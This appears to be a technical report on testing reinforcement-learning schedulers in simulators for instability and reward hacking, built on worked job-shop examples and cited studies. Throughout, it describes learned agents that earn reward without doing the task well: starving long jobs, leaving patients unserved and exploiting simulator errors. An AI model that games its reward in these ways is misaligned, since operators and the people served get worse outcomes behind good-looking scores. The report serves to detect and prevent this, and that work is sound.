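# Testing a reinforcement-learning scheduler in simulation for instability and reward hacking

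## Learned schedulers and the two faults that testing looks for

A scheduler decides which job to do next and which machine, crew or server should do it. Factories, construction projects and computing clusters all need one, and most use fixed rules or planning software. Researchers have also trained schedulers by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Few have been used at real sites. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that more than a decade of research on computing clusters has led to no production use at scale.

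Before a learned scheduler controls a real system, it has to run in a simulator, where testers look for two faults. The first is instability, which means either that small differences in training or data produce large differences in the scheduler's decisions, or that work piles up under its control. The second is reward hacking, where the scheduler scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring while the work goes no better or goes worse.

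### A scheduling problem in miniature

The standard textbook problem is the job shop. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time, and an operation cannot start until the previous one in its job has finished (a precedence constraint). In the flexible job shop, several machines can do the same operation, perhaps at different speeds, so the scheduler must also choose the machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) studies this version.

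*Learning-Based Approaches for Job Shop Scheduling Problems* (Rihane, Dabah and AitZai, 2025) gives a small example with three jobs and three machines. The table below lists the example's processing times, interpreted here as hours, and adds invented due dates.

| Job | Route, with hours on each machine | Due at hour | Finishes at, if job 2 goes first on machine 1 | Finishes at, if job 3 goes first on machine 1 |
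|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine 2 (3), machine 3 (5), machine 1 (2) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Machine 1 (2), machine 2 (3), machine 3 (2) | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | Machine 1 (5), machine 2 (6), machine 3 (3) | 15 | 16 | 14 |

At hour 0 only job 1 needs machine 2, so it starts there. Jobs 2 and 3 both need machine 1, and if no machine is deliberately left idle, the only real choice in the schedule is which of them goes first. Either way, the makespan, which is the time from the start of the schedule to the completion of its last job, is 16 hours, and no other order makes it shorter.

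The two schedules differ in tardiness, which is the time by which a job overruns its due date, or zero if the job is on time. Total tardiness is one hour with job 2 first and six hours, all on job 2, with job 3 first. This difference matters if the site has promised delivery dates, but not if it only needs the floor clear by hour 16.

A dispatching rule makes such choices by a fixed criterion. "Shortest next operation" picks job 2 here, and "most work remaining" picks job 3. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) lists a dozen such rules, including "first in, first out" and "longest wait". They are fast and easy to explain, but Tang and colleagues point out that they consider only the present moment and that no single rule is best on every problem. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially, and Rihane and colleagues note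 that exact optimisation methods can handle only small cases. These limits are a reason to have a program learn the rule instead.

### One decision by a learned dispatcher

Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*, describe a dispatch decision as a request with three parts: a snapshot of the shop, the machine that has just become idle, and the jobs that machine could take next. The scheduler returns one of those jobs. In reinforcement learning, the situation in the shop is called the state, the job the scheduler returns is the action, and the learned rule that maps the scheduler's observations to an action is the policy.

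The policy in Addad (2026), in *Learning in the Tropics*, is very simple. Seven numbers describe each waiting operation, including its duration, its due date and the work left in the job afterwards. The policy multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score s for the operation. It then converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each operation's exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all the candidates.

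This example uses only two of the seven numbers, with invented weights: −1 for each hour of the operation itself and +0.7 for each hour of work left in the job. At hour 0, job 2 scores −2 + 0.7 × 5 = 1.5 and job 3 scores −5 + 0.7 × 9 = 1.3. These scores give job 2 a probability of about 55%. During training, the policy picks at random with these odds, so it sometimes tries job 3 and learns from the result. At test time, Addad's policy picks the job with the highest score.

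Tang and colleagues use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Whenever an operation finishes or a job arrives, the network picks one of ten combinations of dispatching rules, rather than picking a job directly, and that combination places the next operation. This keeps the decisions readable, but the scheduler can't make a choice that none of the ten combinations would make.

After each action the agent receives a reward, the number it learns to maximise. In the same work, the reward is minus the amount the action adds to the makespan of the partial schedule. With job 2 first in the small shop, the rewards for the nine placements are −2, −1, −4, −1, 0, −5, 0, 0 and −3. Their sum, called the return, is −16, which is minus the makespan of the full schedule. The two always match in this way. If C(t) is the makespan after t placements, each reward is C(t) − C(t+1), and in the sum every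 term cancels except the first, which is zero, and the last, which is minus the final makespan. The agent can therefore raise the return only by shortening the schedule.

This reward matches the site's goal if the site wants a short makespan. The return is also −16 with job 3 first, so training would not steer the policy away from the schedule with six late hours.

The policy learns from many such runs. Addad's method runs the policy several times on the same shop, compares each run with the group average, and adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better runs more likely.

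### Why training and first tests happen in a simulator

Addad justifies simulation by saying that learning on the real system is "slow, costly or unsafe", and the training figures support this. For shops with ten jobs and five machines, one training run took 300 rounds of adjustment with 36 simulated episodes each, and every episode covered eight batches of every job, for a total of 86,400 batches. A computer simulated them in about seven seconds, while a real line at one batch a day would need more than 230 years.

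The early part of those years would also be expensive. Addad's policy starts with all its weights at zero, so it picks at random, and on these shops random order cost about eight times as much as the trained policy. Some experiments cannot be run on a live system at all. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a network controller, which cannot deliberately overload a live network to see what happens.

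The usual tool is a discrete-event simulator. It keeps a list of future events, such as arrivals, completions and breakdowns, and moves its clock straight to the earliest one, because nothing changes between events. It then updates the state of the shop, calls the scheduler if a machine is free and work is waiting, and adds the resulting events to the list. In the small shop with job 2 first, the clock goes from 0 to 2, when machine 1 finishes job 2 and starts job 3, and then to 3, when machine 2 finishes job 1. After that it goes to 6, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 16.

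A fixed-step simulator would instead tick through all sixteen hours. Addad found this kind 1.4 to 2.1 times slower, and also pointed out that if real start times fall between ticks, rounding each one up to the next tick simulates a slightly different shop.

A simulator needs a rule for ordering simultaneous events. *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints* (Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann, 2025) presents JobShopLab, an open-source simulator in which breakdowns always come first, deliveries come before machine starts, and machine completions come before collections. These rules matter to a tester because the learned policy adapts to them, as it does to everything else in the simulator.

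In the simulator, a random-number generator produces breakdowns, arrival times and other chance events, and one number, the seed, determines all its draws. By reusing a seed, a tester can put two schedulers through exactly the same bad week. Testers can never make that comparison at a real site, though a real site includes things the simulator leaves out.

### Instability

The word covers three troubles that have little to do with each other.

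Training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different policies. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training simulated robots, shows this with a drone that learns to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced policies with identical parameters, while five runs with different seeds each produced a different policy. The standard deviation of final returns across the different seeds was 7% of the mean.

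Different policies are a problem when some work worse than others, which is often the case. In a 2018 study summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues trained five leading algorithms on six simulated control tasks, varying only the seed. The learning curves from different seeds did not overlap.

A finished policy can also overreact to its input. In the earlier example, the two scores were 1.5 and 1.3. If the database overstated job 3's remaining nine hours by twenty minutes, an error of less than 4%, job 3's score would rise from 1.3 to 1.53. Job 3 would then go first, and total tardiness would rise from one hour to six. Most decisions aren't this close, but a busy shop makes so many that some are likely to be.

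Whether such flips matter depends on whether the tester measures individual decisions or overall results. Khilji and colleagues tested three well-known learned controllers for computing clusters. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input corrupted the policies' decisions, but the aggregate outcome held up in those simulators. That result is less reassuring for a factory than for a cluster, because every reversed decision in a factory may send a crew across the floor or force a change of tools. A tester therefore has reason to record changed decisions as well as changed totals.

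The remaining problem, a backlog that grows without limit, appears only in operation. No scheduler can prevent this if more work arrives than the machines could ever do, but if the machines could have kept up, the policy is at fault. Suppose seven hours of work arrive each day for a machine with eight hours available. A policy that wastes an hour and a half a day on idling and tool changes falls half an hour further behind every day. After a simulated week the backlog is three and a half hours, which is easy to overlook, and after a year it exceeds 180 hours.

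*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes a variant of Decima, a learned scheduler, that lacked the information it needed to recognise small jobs or gauge the load on the cluster. Without this information, its policy "quickly becomes unstable as the load increases". A test at light load alone could have missed the instability.

Textbooks also use "instability" for the breakdown of training itself, when estimates explode or turn into invalid numbers. Bista lists the symptoms in a table. Whoever trains the policy usually sees them in the training logs, long before a tester receives the policy.

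### Reward hacking

The true objective is what the operators want from a schedule. The reward is a proxy for it, used because training needs a single number that a program can compute after every step. Bista defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task.

Suppose the scheduler of machine 1 earns one point for every operation the machine finishes. Job 3, with its five-hour operation, is waiting, and a new two-hour operation arrives every two hours. In an eight-hour shift, a policy that runs only the short operations earns four points. A policy that starts with job 3 has time for just one short operation afterwards and earns two. Training therefore favours the policy that never starts job 3. This raises the return and keeps the machine busy, but job 3's customer never receives the order.

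In the telltale pattern of reward hacking, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) expresses in symbols, a proxy score rises from one stage of training to the next while a separate assessment of the task falls. The paper warns against defining reward hacking by this pattern alone, because an exploit may be present from the start, so that no turning point appears, or may raise the score without changing the quality of the work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one.

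The tester needs operational measures that were not part of the reward: lateness, the longest wait, the backlog and the number of schedule changes. Bista distinguishes between a reward, which is a training signal, a metric, which supports a claim about performance, and a constraint, which the site will not give up for any amount of reward.

### Why the two faults need different tests

The policy that never starts job 3 would pass every test for stability. The difference between four points and two is easy to learn, so training with another seed would very probably produce the same policy. A twenty-minute error in the durations would not change the policy's choice, because a five-hour operation would still look longer than a two-hour one. The backlog stays flat because machine 1 finishes the short operations as fast as they arrive, leaving only job 3. Checking the longest wait would reveal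 that job 3 never starts.

Addad's experiments are an example of the opposite case. The cost is the squared gap between each job's completion time and its due date, with late jobs weighted three times as heavily, and the reward is minus that cost. The tests use the same cost, so the policy is trained and tested on the same objective. Yet for shops with ten jobs, five machines and exact processing times, the standard deviation of the cost across five seeds was 15.3% of the mean, and two of the five policies were markedly worse than the rest.

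Addad also compared each of the five policies with a conventional controller that evaluates about 300 candidate schedules per batch. One policy's cost was 14.6% lower than the controller's, and the other four had costs between 10.7% and 48.2% higher. Someone who trained only once could have reported in good faith that the learned policy beat the controller or that it did much worse. Someone auditing the reward would have found nothing wrong, and the policies' learned weights were too similar for a quick look to reveal the problem. On the smallest shops, with three jobs and three machines, the spread was under 3%, so a reassuring result on a small problem doesn't carry over to a larger one.

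Both faults can also occur together in one scheduler, when training finds a loophole with one random seed but not with another. In that case, an audit that finds no reward hacking in one training run is weak evidence that the next run will be free of it.

The tester sets the measures, baseline controllers and pass marks before any test, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. The tester then repeats runs to measure stability, and runs stress tests with stale data, altered workloads and a deliberate search for failures. The next step is to use those results to look for reward hacking. If there is any, the designers change the reward, the actions or the constraints, and the tests begin again. The tester then considers what the simulator leaves out, and finally runs a limited trial on the site.

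## How a scheduling agent earns reward without scheduling well

A scheduling agent can raise its return without scheduling better in at least five ways. It can starve a few jobs whose delays barely change the average, or leave them unfinished so that they aren't counted. It can collect intermediate rewards that don't add up to the final goal, or do things that the reward penalizes too lightly. It can also rely on events that happen in the simulator but not on the site. The agent doesn't need to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever choices led to a higher return.

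### Averages that hide a starved job

A job starves when others keep going ahead of it. A common measure of delay on computing clusters is slowdown, a job's total time in the system divided by its processing time, so a job that never waits has a slowdown of 1. Mean slowdown is a sensible measure, since people expect short jobs to finish quickly, but starving a long job raises it only a little.

Suppose one machine has a ten-hour job waiting at hour 0, and a one-hour job arrives every hour from hour 0 to hour 19. If small jobs always go first, each of the twenty starts on arrival and has a slowdown of 1. The large job starts at hour 20 and finishes at hour 30, for a slowdown of 3. The mean slowdown is 23/21, or about 1.10. If the large job goes first, its slowdown is 1, but every small job waits ten hours and has a slowdown of 11. The mean slowdown is then 221/21, or about 10.5.

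| Measure | Small jobs first | Large job first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slowdown, all jobs finished | 1.10 | 10.5 |
| Mean wait | 1.0 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Longest wait | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Makespan | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Jobs finished by hour 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Mean slowdown of jobs finished by hour 20 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

An agent trained on mean slowdown earns more reward by postponing the large job at every point in the run. If the large job starts at hour s, the slowdowns sum to 221 − 9.9s. Each hour of delay saves one small job a ten-hour wait, which lowers the sum by 10, but raises the large job's slowdown by only 0.1.

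Running the simulation for longer doesn't expose the problem. If small jobs arrive for N hours instead of 20 and the scheduler runs them first, the mean slowdown is (1.1N + 1)/(N + 1), which stays below 1.1 for any N. After 1,000 hours, the large job has waited about six weeks, and the mean still rounds to 1.10.

### When starvation is a legitimate trade-off

In the thirty-hour version, putting small jobs first may be what the operators want. Twenty customers avoid a ten-hour wait, and one customer waits twenty hours instead of none. If the operators would accept this after seeing the longest wait, the trade-off is legitimate. If they have promised to start every job within twelve hours, the same schedule is reward hacking, because it raises the return by breaking a promise they would not give up.

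*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sharpens this distinction by defining reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a base policy. For a scheduler, the natural base policy is the controller the site already uses. A learned scheduler that makes some jobs wait longer is not hacking if it still does better than that controller on the true objective. The definition only helps if the operators can say how much one very long wait weighs against many short ones. Two sites that weigh them differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same schedule.

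### The jobs that waited 170 days

*Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (Fan, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reports that a learned scheduler starved large jobs, keeping those that needed about 4,000 nodes (computers) in the queue for 170 days. The wait occurred in a simulation that replayed the job log of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The result covers only one learned method, a modified version of the cluster scheduler Decima.

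The schedule would still be very bad. No job in the log ran for more than a day, so a job that waited 170 days had a slowdown of at least 171. The longest wait in the same simulation was 13 days under first come, first served with backfilling. Backfilling lets small jobs fill gaps as long as they don't delay a job that already has a reservation.

But the 170 days are weak evidence of reward hacking, because a policy that picked jobs at random reached the same figure. Fan and colleagues attribute the figure to the lack of reservations. A 4,000-node job needs almost all of the 4,360 nodes in the simulation to be free at once. If the scheduler can only start jobs that fit at that moment, small jobs keep taking nodes as they come free. A reservation holds nodes back until enough are available, but the modified Decima had no action for making one.

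Reservations aren't the whole explanation either. An optimisation method without them had a longest wait only about twice that of the paper's own learned schedulers, which do make reservations. The reward is unlikely to be the cause, since for Theta it gave equal weight to serving long-waiting jobs, serving large jobs and keeping nodes busy. The paper presents its two-level network as the difference between its own schedulers and the modified Decima, which implies that both were trained on this reward. If so, large jobs starved even though the scheduler was rewarded for serving them, and a tester who increased the weight on large jobs might have achieved nothing.

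The modified Decima did well on utilisation, the share of node-hours in use, but poorly on wait times and slowdowns. It would have passed a test that reported only utilisation.

The paper's own schedulers are a better example of a trade-off. They lowered the average wait, but their longest waits were 16 and 20 days, compared with 13 days under first come, first served. An operator can use these figures to decide whether the shorter average wait justifies the longer maximum.

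### Jobs that nobody counts

In the one-machine example, suppose the tester stops the run at hour 20 and averages the slowdown of only the finished jobs. A policy that runs small jobs first gets a perfect mean slowdown of 1.0, because the large job has never started and is left out of the average.

The missing job has to be counted, but counting it barely changes the mean slowdown. At hour 20 the job cannot finish before hour 30, so its slowdown will be at least 3, and including it at that value raises the mean from 1.0 to 1.10. The longest wait, however, rises from zero to 20 hours. Fan and colleagues avoid the cut-off in training by ending each episode only when the agent has scheduled every job in the set.

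A similar fault arises when the agent's own actions change which jobs are in the average. For computing centres that want short waits, Fan and colleagues suggest a reward that averages −1/t over the waiting jobs. If t is a job's estimated running time in hours, which is how the paper first uses the symbol, a queue with a ten-hour job and a one-hour job scores −0.55. Starting the one-hour job improves the score to −0.1, while starting the ten-hour job worsens it to −1. Ten waiting ten-hour jobs also score −0.1, the same as one, so the agent isn't penalised for letting a queue of ten-hour jobs grow. If t is instead the time a job has waited, the score improves as the jobs wait longer.

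It is unknown whether any agent exploited this. Fan and colleagues used the formula for a second supercomputer, Cori, and their schedulers did well there overall, but Fan and colleagues report waits by job size only for Theta. Their schedulers choose jobs from a window at the front of the queue and make reservations, which would limit the harm.

### Intermediate rewards that part from the goal

If the goal is a short makespan, the simplest reward is a single penalty at the end of the schedule. This gives an agent little help working out which of several hundred decisions mattered, so designers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

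Park, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems*, set the reward to minus the number of waiting jobs at each moment. They argue that keeping this number low is strongly associated with a short makespan. It is, but the two goals are different. If all jobs are present at the start and their processing times are fixed, the total waiting time equals the sum of the jobs' completion times minus the total work. The total work is constant, so the agent maximises this reward by minimising the average completion time.

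Even with only two jobs, the order that minimizes waiting can take longer to finish all the work. Suppose the short job needs one hour on a cutter, and the long job needs two hours on the same cutter and then three on a press. If the short job goes first, the long job waits one hour and finishes at hour 6. If the long job goes first, the short job waits two hours and finishes at hour 3, and the long job finishes at hour 5.

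| | Short job first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|
| Makespan | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Return when each waiting job costs 1 per hour | −1 | −2 |
| Return when the reward is work placed minus idle machine time | 0 | 2 |

With the waiting-job reward, an agent learns to run the short job first and finishes an hour later. Even so, Park and colleagues report that the method produces shorter schedules than common dispatching rules on standard benchmarks, so a reward that misranks some schedules can still be useful for training. A tester needs to check whether the trained policy produces the schedules that the reward misranks.

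The last row of the table follows Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, whose reward is the length of each operation placed minus any machine idle time that results. They describe this as different from minimising makespan but closely related. The two goals coincide exactly if the simulator counts idle time on every machine until the last job finishes, because total idle time is then the number of machines times the makespan, minus the total work. They can differ if the simulator stops counting a machine's idle time after its last operation, or if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

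Tassel and colleagues offer training curves, in which makespan falls as reward rises, as evidence of the link between the two. The curves are running averages over 2,000 episodes, averaged again over many problems. They support using the reward as a training signal, but the averaging would hide a minority of problems on which the reward rose and the schedule got longer.

Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues (2026) report this kind of hacking most directly, in *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems*. Their agent chooses among dispatching rules. With most of the shaped rewards they tried, the agent took shortcuts that raised the intermediate reward but worsened the final makespan, so they went back to a single penalty at the end.

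The paper gives no figures for this and doesn't describe the rewards that failed. Makespan could have worsened by 1% or 50%, and the agent may simply have trained badly with some of the shaped rewards. The finding is still useful because researchers seldom publish the rewards they abandoned.

Their choice made learning harder, because with 20 jobs and 20 machines the agent gets feedback only once, after 400 operations. To help, Lassoued and colleagues had the agent keep each chosen rule for five steps, and the average makespan over eight benchmark problems was 2,860, against 2,915 when it could switch at every step. Some forms of shaping, such as potential-based shaping, give frequent feedback without changing which policy is best, and a later section on repairs covers them.

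### Overfitting can look like hacking

A policy may also earn a good return in training and then schedule badly elsewhere without exploiting a loophole. *ReSched* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for the flexible job shop. One was the change-in-makespan reward described earlier, whose return is minus the final makespan. Another was minus the increase in a lower bound, an estimate of the earliest time the whole schedule could finish if every remaining operation ran on its fastest machine without waiting.

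The results below are average percentage gaps between the agent's makespan and that of a reference solution, so lower is better. All the training problems were synthetic, meaning a program generated them at random.

| Test problems | Lower-bound reward | Change-in-makespan reward |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, same size as in training | 12.25 | 13.05 |
| Synthetic, larger | 3.09 | 2.24 |
| Open benchmarks | 9.56 | 12.19 |

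Xiao and colleagues interpret this as the change-in-makespan reward leading the policy to overfit the synthetic problems and do worse on benchmarks that other people had designed.

The policy's bad schedules on some benchmarks can't be reward hacking in any interesting sense, because a long schedule can't score well under either reward. The lower-bound rewards add up to the initial estimate minus the final makespan, and the initial estimate is fixed before the agent acts. Apart from a mild discount on later rewards, both returns therefore rank finished schedules in the same order. Where the policy schedules badly, its return is also low, whereas hacking would keep the return high while the schedule got worse on the same problem. The remedies also differ, since overfitting calls for more varied training problems and hacking for a change to what the agent can gain.

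The evidence for overfitting is mixed. The change-in-makespan policy was slightly worse even on problems of the size it trained on, where an overfitted policy would be expected to do well. Its advantage on larger synthetic problems may be chance. When Xiao and colleagues trained the lower-bound version without discounting from three seeds, the average gap on those problems ranged from 2.34 to 4.42, a wider spread than the difference between the two rewards. The policy's worse performance on the open benchmarks seems more reliable, because the same three runs differed there by only half a point.

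### Costs priced too low

A reward often includes a penalty for undesirable actions, such as changing tools. Suppose the agent loses one point for each hour of lateness and 0.1 points for each tool change, but a tool change harms the site as much as an hour of lateness. If an extra change saves 0.2 hours of lateness, the agent gains 0.1 points and the site loses the equivalent of 0.8 hours. With forty such changes a week, the return goes up by 4 while the site is worse off by the equivalent of 32 hours. The agent will gain reward at the site's expense whenever the benefit of an action is greater than its penalty in the reward but smaller than the harm it does.

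The penalty for tool changes is too small, but only someone who knows what a tool change costs can spot this. Other readers of the reward formula may see the penalty and conclude that tool changes are under control. The stress tests described later include a learned autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, whose reward also penalized reconfigurations too lightly.

A reward can also cap a penalty that should keep growing. In the Theta reward, the term for long-waiting jobs is the average wait of the chosen jobs divided by the longest wait in the queue, with a weight of one third. Passing over the oldest job can therefore never lower the reward by more than a third of a point per decision, whether that job has waited two days or 170.

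Leaving a cost out altogether gives it a price of zero, which is how the makespan reward treated lateness in the three-job shop.

### Errors in the simulator

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn to schedule badly if the simulator models the effects of its actions incorrectly. Suppose a simulator rounds every operation's duration to the nearest hour. A job can go through one operation of 2.6 hours on a large machine, or two operations of 1.4 hours each on a small one. In the simulator the large machine takes three hours and the small one takes two, so the agent learns to use the small machine. On the site the small machine takes 2.8 hours, which is 0.2 hours longer than the large one. Over 100 jobs, the agent's choice saves 100 machine-hours in the simulator but uses 20 extra machine-hours on the site.

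Rounding errors in the simulator would tend to cancel out for a dispatching rule that nobody tuned on it. Training removes that protection because it searches for choices that score well, and a choice may score well only because the error is in its favour. An audit of the reward will not find this problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls it model exploitation and defines it as a reversal in which one policy is better than another under the simulator's rules but worse under the real ones.

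### What the theory says

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state in symbols the definition of a hackable reward mentioned earlier. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

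In the two-job shop, the waiting-job reward and the makespan goal are a hackable pair, because they rank the two possible schedules in opposite orders.

The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the reward is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than a better one, and leaving out the kitchen seems safe.

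That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, so it averages half a room both in reward and in rooms actually cleaned. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns no reward. The first robot gets more reward even though the second cleans more rooms on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases, when one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for a finite set of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the proof needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case.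 Even then, a tester's own reward may not belong to such a pair.

The theorem implies that nobody can certify a reward as safe for every policy that training might produce unless the reward ranks policies exactly as the true objective does. A tester therefore has to examine the policy that training produced, and do so again after retraining.

The theorem does not imply that a given scheduler will hack its reward. The definition requires only that a reversal exist somewhere, even if it involves policies that training would never reach or a difference too small to matter. It also covers harmless cases, in which an excellent policy earns a low proxy reward and training does not select it. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict. They also cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five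 of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict. That definition is closer to what a tester can check, since it compares one trained policy with one base policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to simulators. If the policy set is similarly rich, any simulator that ranks policies differently from the real site is exploitable, leaving aside cases where all policies are equally good. The paper also shows how large the reversal can be. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and let H be the effective number of steps over which rewards count. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a rearrangement of the paper's result gives the largest possible reversal as

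ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

If the simulator has a 1% error at each step, then over ten steps one policy can score up to 0.8 points higher than another in the simulator and up to 0.8 points lower at the site, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These are worst cases, and the paper contains no scheduling experiment. But a schedule can easily involve hundreds of decisions, and over that many steps, a simulator that is 99% accurate at each step gives very little assurance about which policy is better.

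## Choosing measures, baselines and pass marks before the first test

Before running any tests, the tester writes down what to measure, what counts as a pass, which other controllers to compare with, and how many runs to make. Otherwise the same results can support opposite verdicts, depending on which measure the tester chooses afterwards. Rînciog (2023), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling*, trained one scheduler with AlphaGo Zero and compared it with simple dispatching rules on 6,000 simulated job shops. The scheduler had the shortest makespan on about 1,700 of them, more than any rule did. But four of the rules had a better average makespan, and the scheduler's average was less than 0.02% better than that of picking jobs at random.

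### Operational measures and their pass marks

The table below is a sample for a factory. The pass marks are invented, and a real site would base them on its delivery promises and its current controller's record.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sample pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tardiness | Average hours late over all jobs due in the run, counting on-time jobs as zero | No more than 1 hour above the present controller |
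| Worst tardiness | Hours late of the latest job, including jobs still unfinished | 24 hours |
| Longest wait | Longest time between a job's arrival and its first start, including jobs that never start | 12 hours |
| Backlog at the end | Hours of work waiting on day 90, minus hours waiting on day 45 | 8 hours |
| Schedule churn | Times per shift that an already assigned job moves to another machine or start time | 5 |
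| Broken constraints | Violations found by an independent checker | 0 |

A scheduler has to pass every row, so a good average can't make up for a job that never starts. The length of the run belongs in the plan too. The policy described earlier, which fell half an hour further behind each day, adds 22.5 hours of backlog between day 45 and day 90 and fails, but it would have passed a one-week test.

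The tester calculates these figures from the finished schedule and never from the reward log. Some will overlap with the reward, since a site that cares about lateness will probably train on it, but others should measure things the reward omits. The reward in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, omits patients who never have their operation. The hospital scheduler receives u − cω² for each operation it starts, where u is a credit for that type of surgery, ω is the patient's wait, and c sets the penalty for waiting. Once the wait exceeds √(u/c), the agent gets a higher return by leaving the patient in the queue than by operating. With invented values of u = 100 and c = 1, and the paper's six-minute time slots, that happens after one hour.

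Liu and colleagues could not have detected such a policy from the reward alone, but they also report the number of emergencies left unserved, which would expose it. They found that their learned scheduler did better than six dispatching rules across seven measures, so there is no sign that it exploited the gap.

Merging the measures into a single score is risky because the result can depend on which other controllers are in the comparison. In a benchmark of server controllers described below, a learned controller broke its service limits 31 times on one workload, while a simple rule broke them 11 times. Their combined scores were 0.04 and 0.01, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The scores were so close because a third controller had broken the limits 792 times, which stretched the scale.

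A tester may still think of a useful new measure during testing. In *FABRICATIO-RL*, which presents a simulator for testing production schedulers, Rinciog and Meyer (2021) recommend recording all the underlying quantities at every step, such as queue lengths, waits and machine use. The tester can then calculate the new measure for earlier runs, but should apply its pass mark only to new ones.

### An independent schedule checker

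All these figures are valid only if the schedule can be carried out. If a bug lets the simulator start some operations too early, training will favour schedules that exploit the bug, and the simulated results will look excellent. To guard against this, someone other than the simulator's programmer writes a separate program to check schedules against the site's list of constraints, without reusing any of the simulator's code.

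This checker reads the finished schedule, which lists the machine, start and finish of every operation. It confirms that each operation of a finished job appears exactly once, on a machine that can do it, and for the full time it needed in that run. It then sorts the operations on each machine, and those in each job, by start time and checks that none starts before the previous one ends. It runs similar checks for tool changes, shift hours and breakdowns. It also recalculates tardiness, waits and makespan, and the tester compares the results with the simulator's figures.

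In the three-job shop from the start of the report, a simulator that failed to enforce the precedence constraint could produce a better result than any possible schedule. With job 2 first, job 3 leaves machine 1 at hour 7, goes through machine 2 and then machine 3, and finishes at hour 16, an hour late. Machine 2 is free from hour 6. If the simulator wrongly started job 3 there at hour 6, the job would finish at hour 15, giving a makespan of 15 hours with no late jobs. A check for machine overlaps alone would miss the error because no machine runs two jobs at once. The checker catches it because job 3 is on two machines between hours 6 and 7.

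Testers should not assume that training has taught a policy to respect constraints. Rînciog trained some agents to choose the next operation directly, and an invalid choice brought a heavy penalty and ended the run. The agents averaged about four valid choices before an invalid one, while a full schedule needed about seventy. Any valid schedule from such an agent therefore depends on the simulator to enforce the constraints, and an error in that enforcement becomes an error in the schedule.

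The checker can also have bugs. A simple precaution is to give it schedules with deliberate faults, such as the impossible one above, and see whether it rejects them all.

### Which controllers to compare with

The site's current controller has to be one baseline, because the learned scheduler would replace it. But that controller may be badly set up, and beating it might then show only that its settings should be changed. The tester therefore adds well-tuned dispatching rules and a solver, a program that searches many possible schedules for a good one. A stress test described later shows that a weak baseline can change the apparent result fortyfold.

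Rînciog reviewed 98 papers on reinforcement learning for production scheduling and judged the baselines inadequate in 67, including ten with no usable baseline. Among studies with random events, only 16% compared the learned scheduler with both simple rules and a search method.

Rînciog's own experiments show how much the choice matters. The results below come from a simulator called FabricatioRL, for a flexible job shop with random job arrivals, and are again averaged over 6,000 problems. DQN is another widely used learning method. Monte Carlo tree search tries out options in copies of the simulation before each decision. CP3 repeatedly plans a few operations ahead with a constraint solver.

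| Scheduler | Average makespan | Computing time for a whole schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CP3 | 6,543 | 176 seconds |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 7,159 | 1,228 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero | 7,253 | 49 seconds |
| Shortest processing time | 7,258 | Under 1 second |
| DQN | 7,281 | 2 seconds |

AlphaGo Zero ranks first when compared only with dispatching rules, but it beats the best rule by just 0.07%. When the comparison includes the solver, its schedules are 10.8% longer than the best available.

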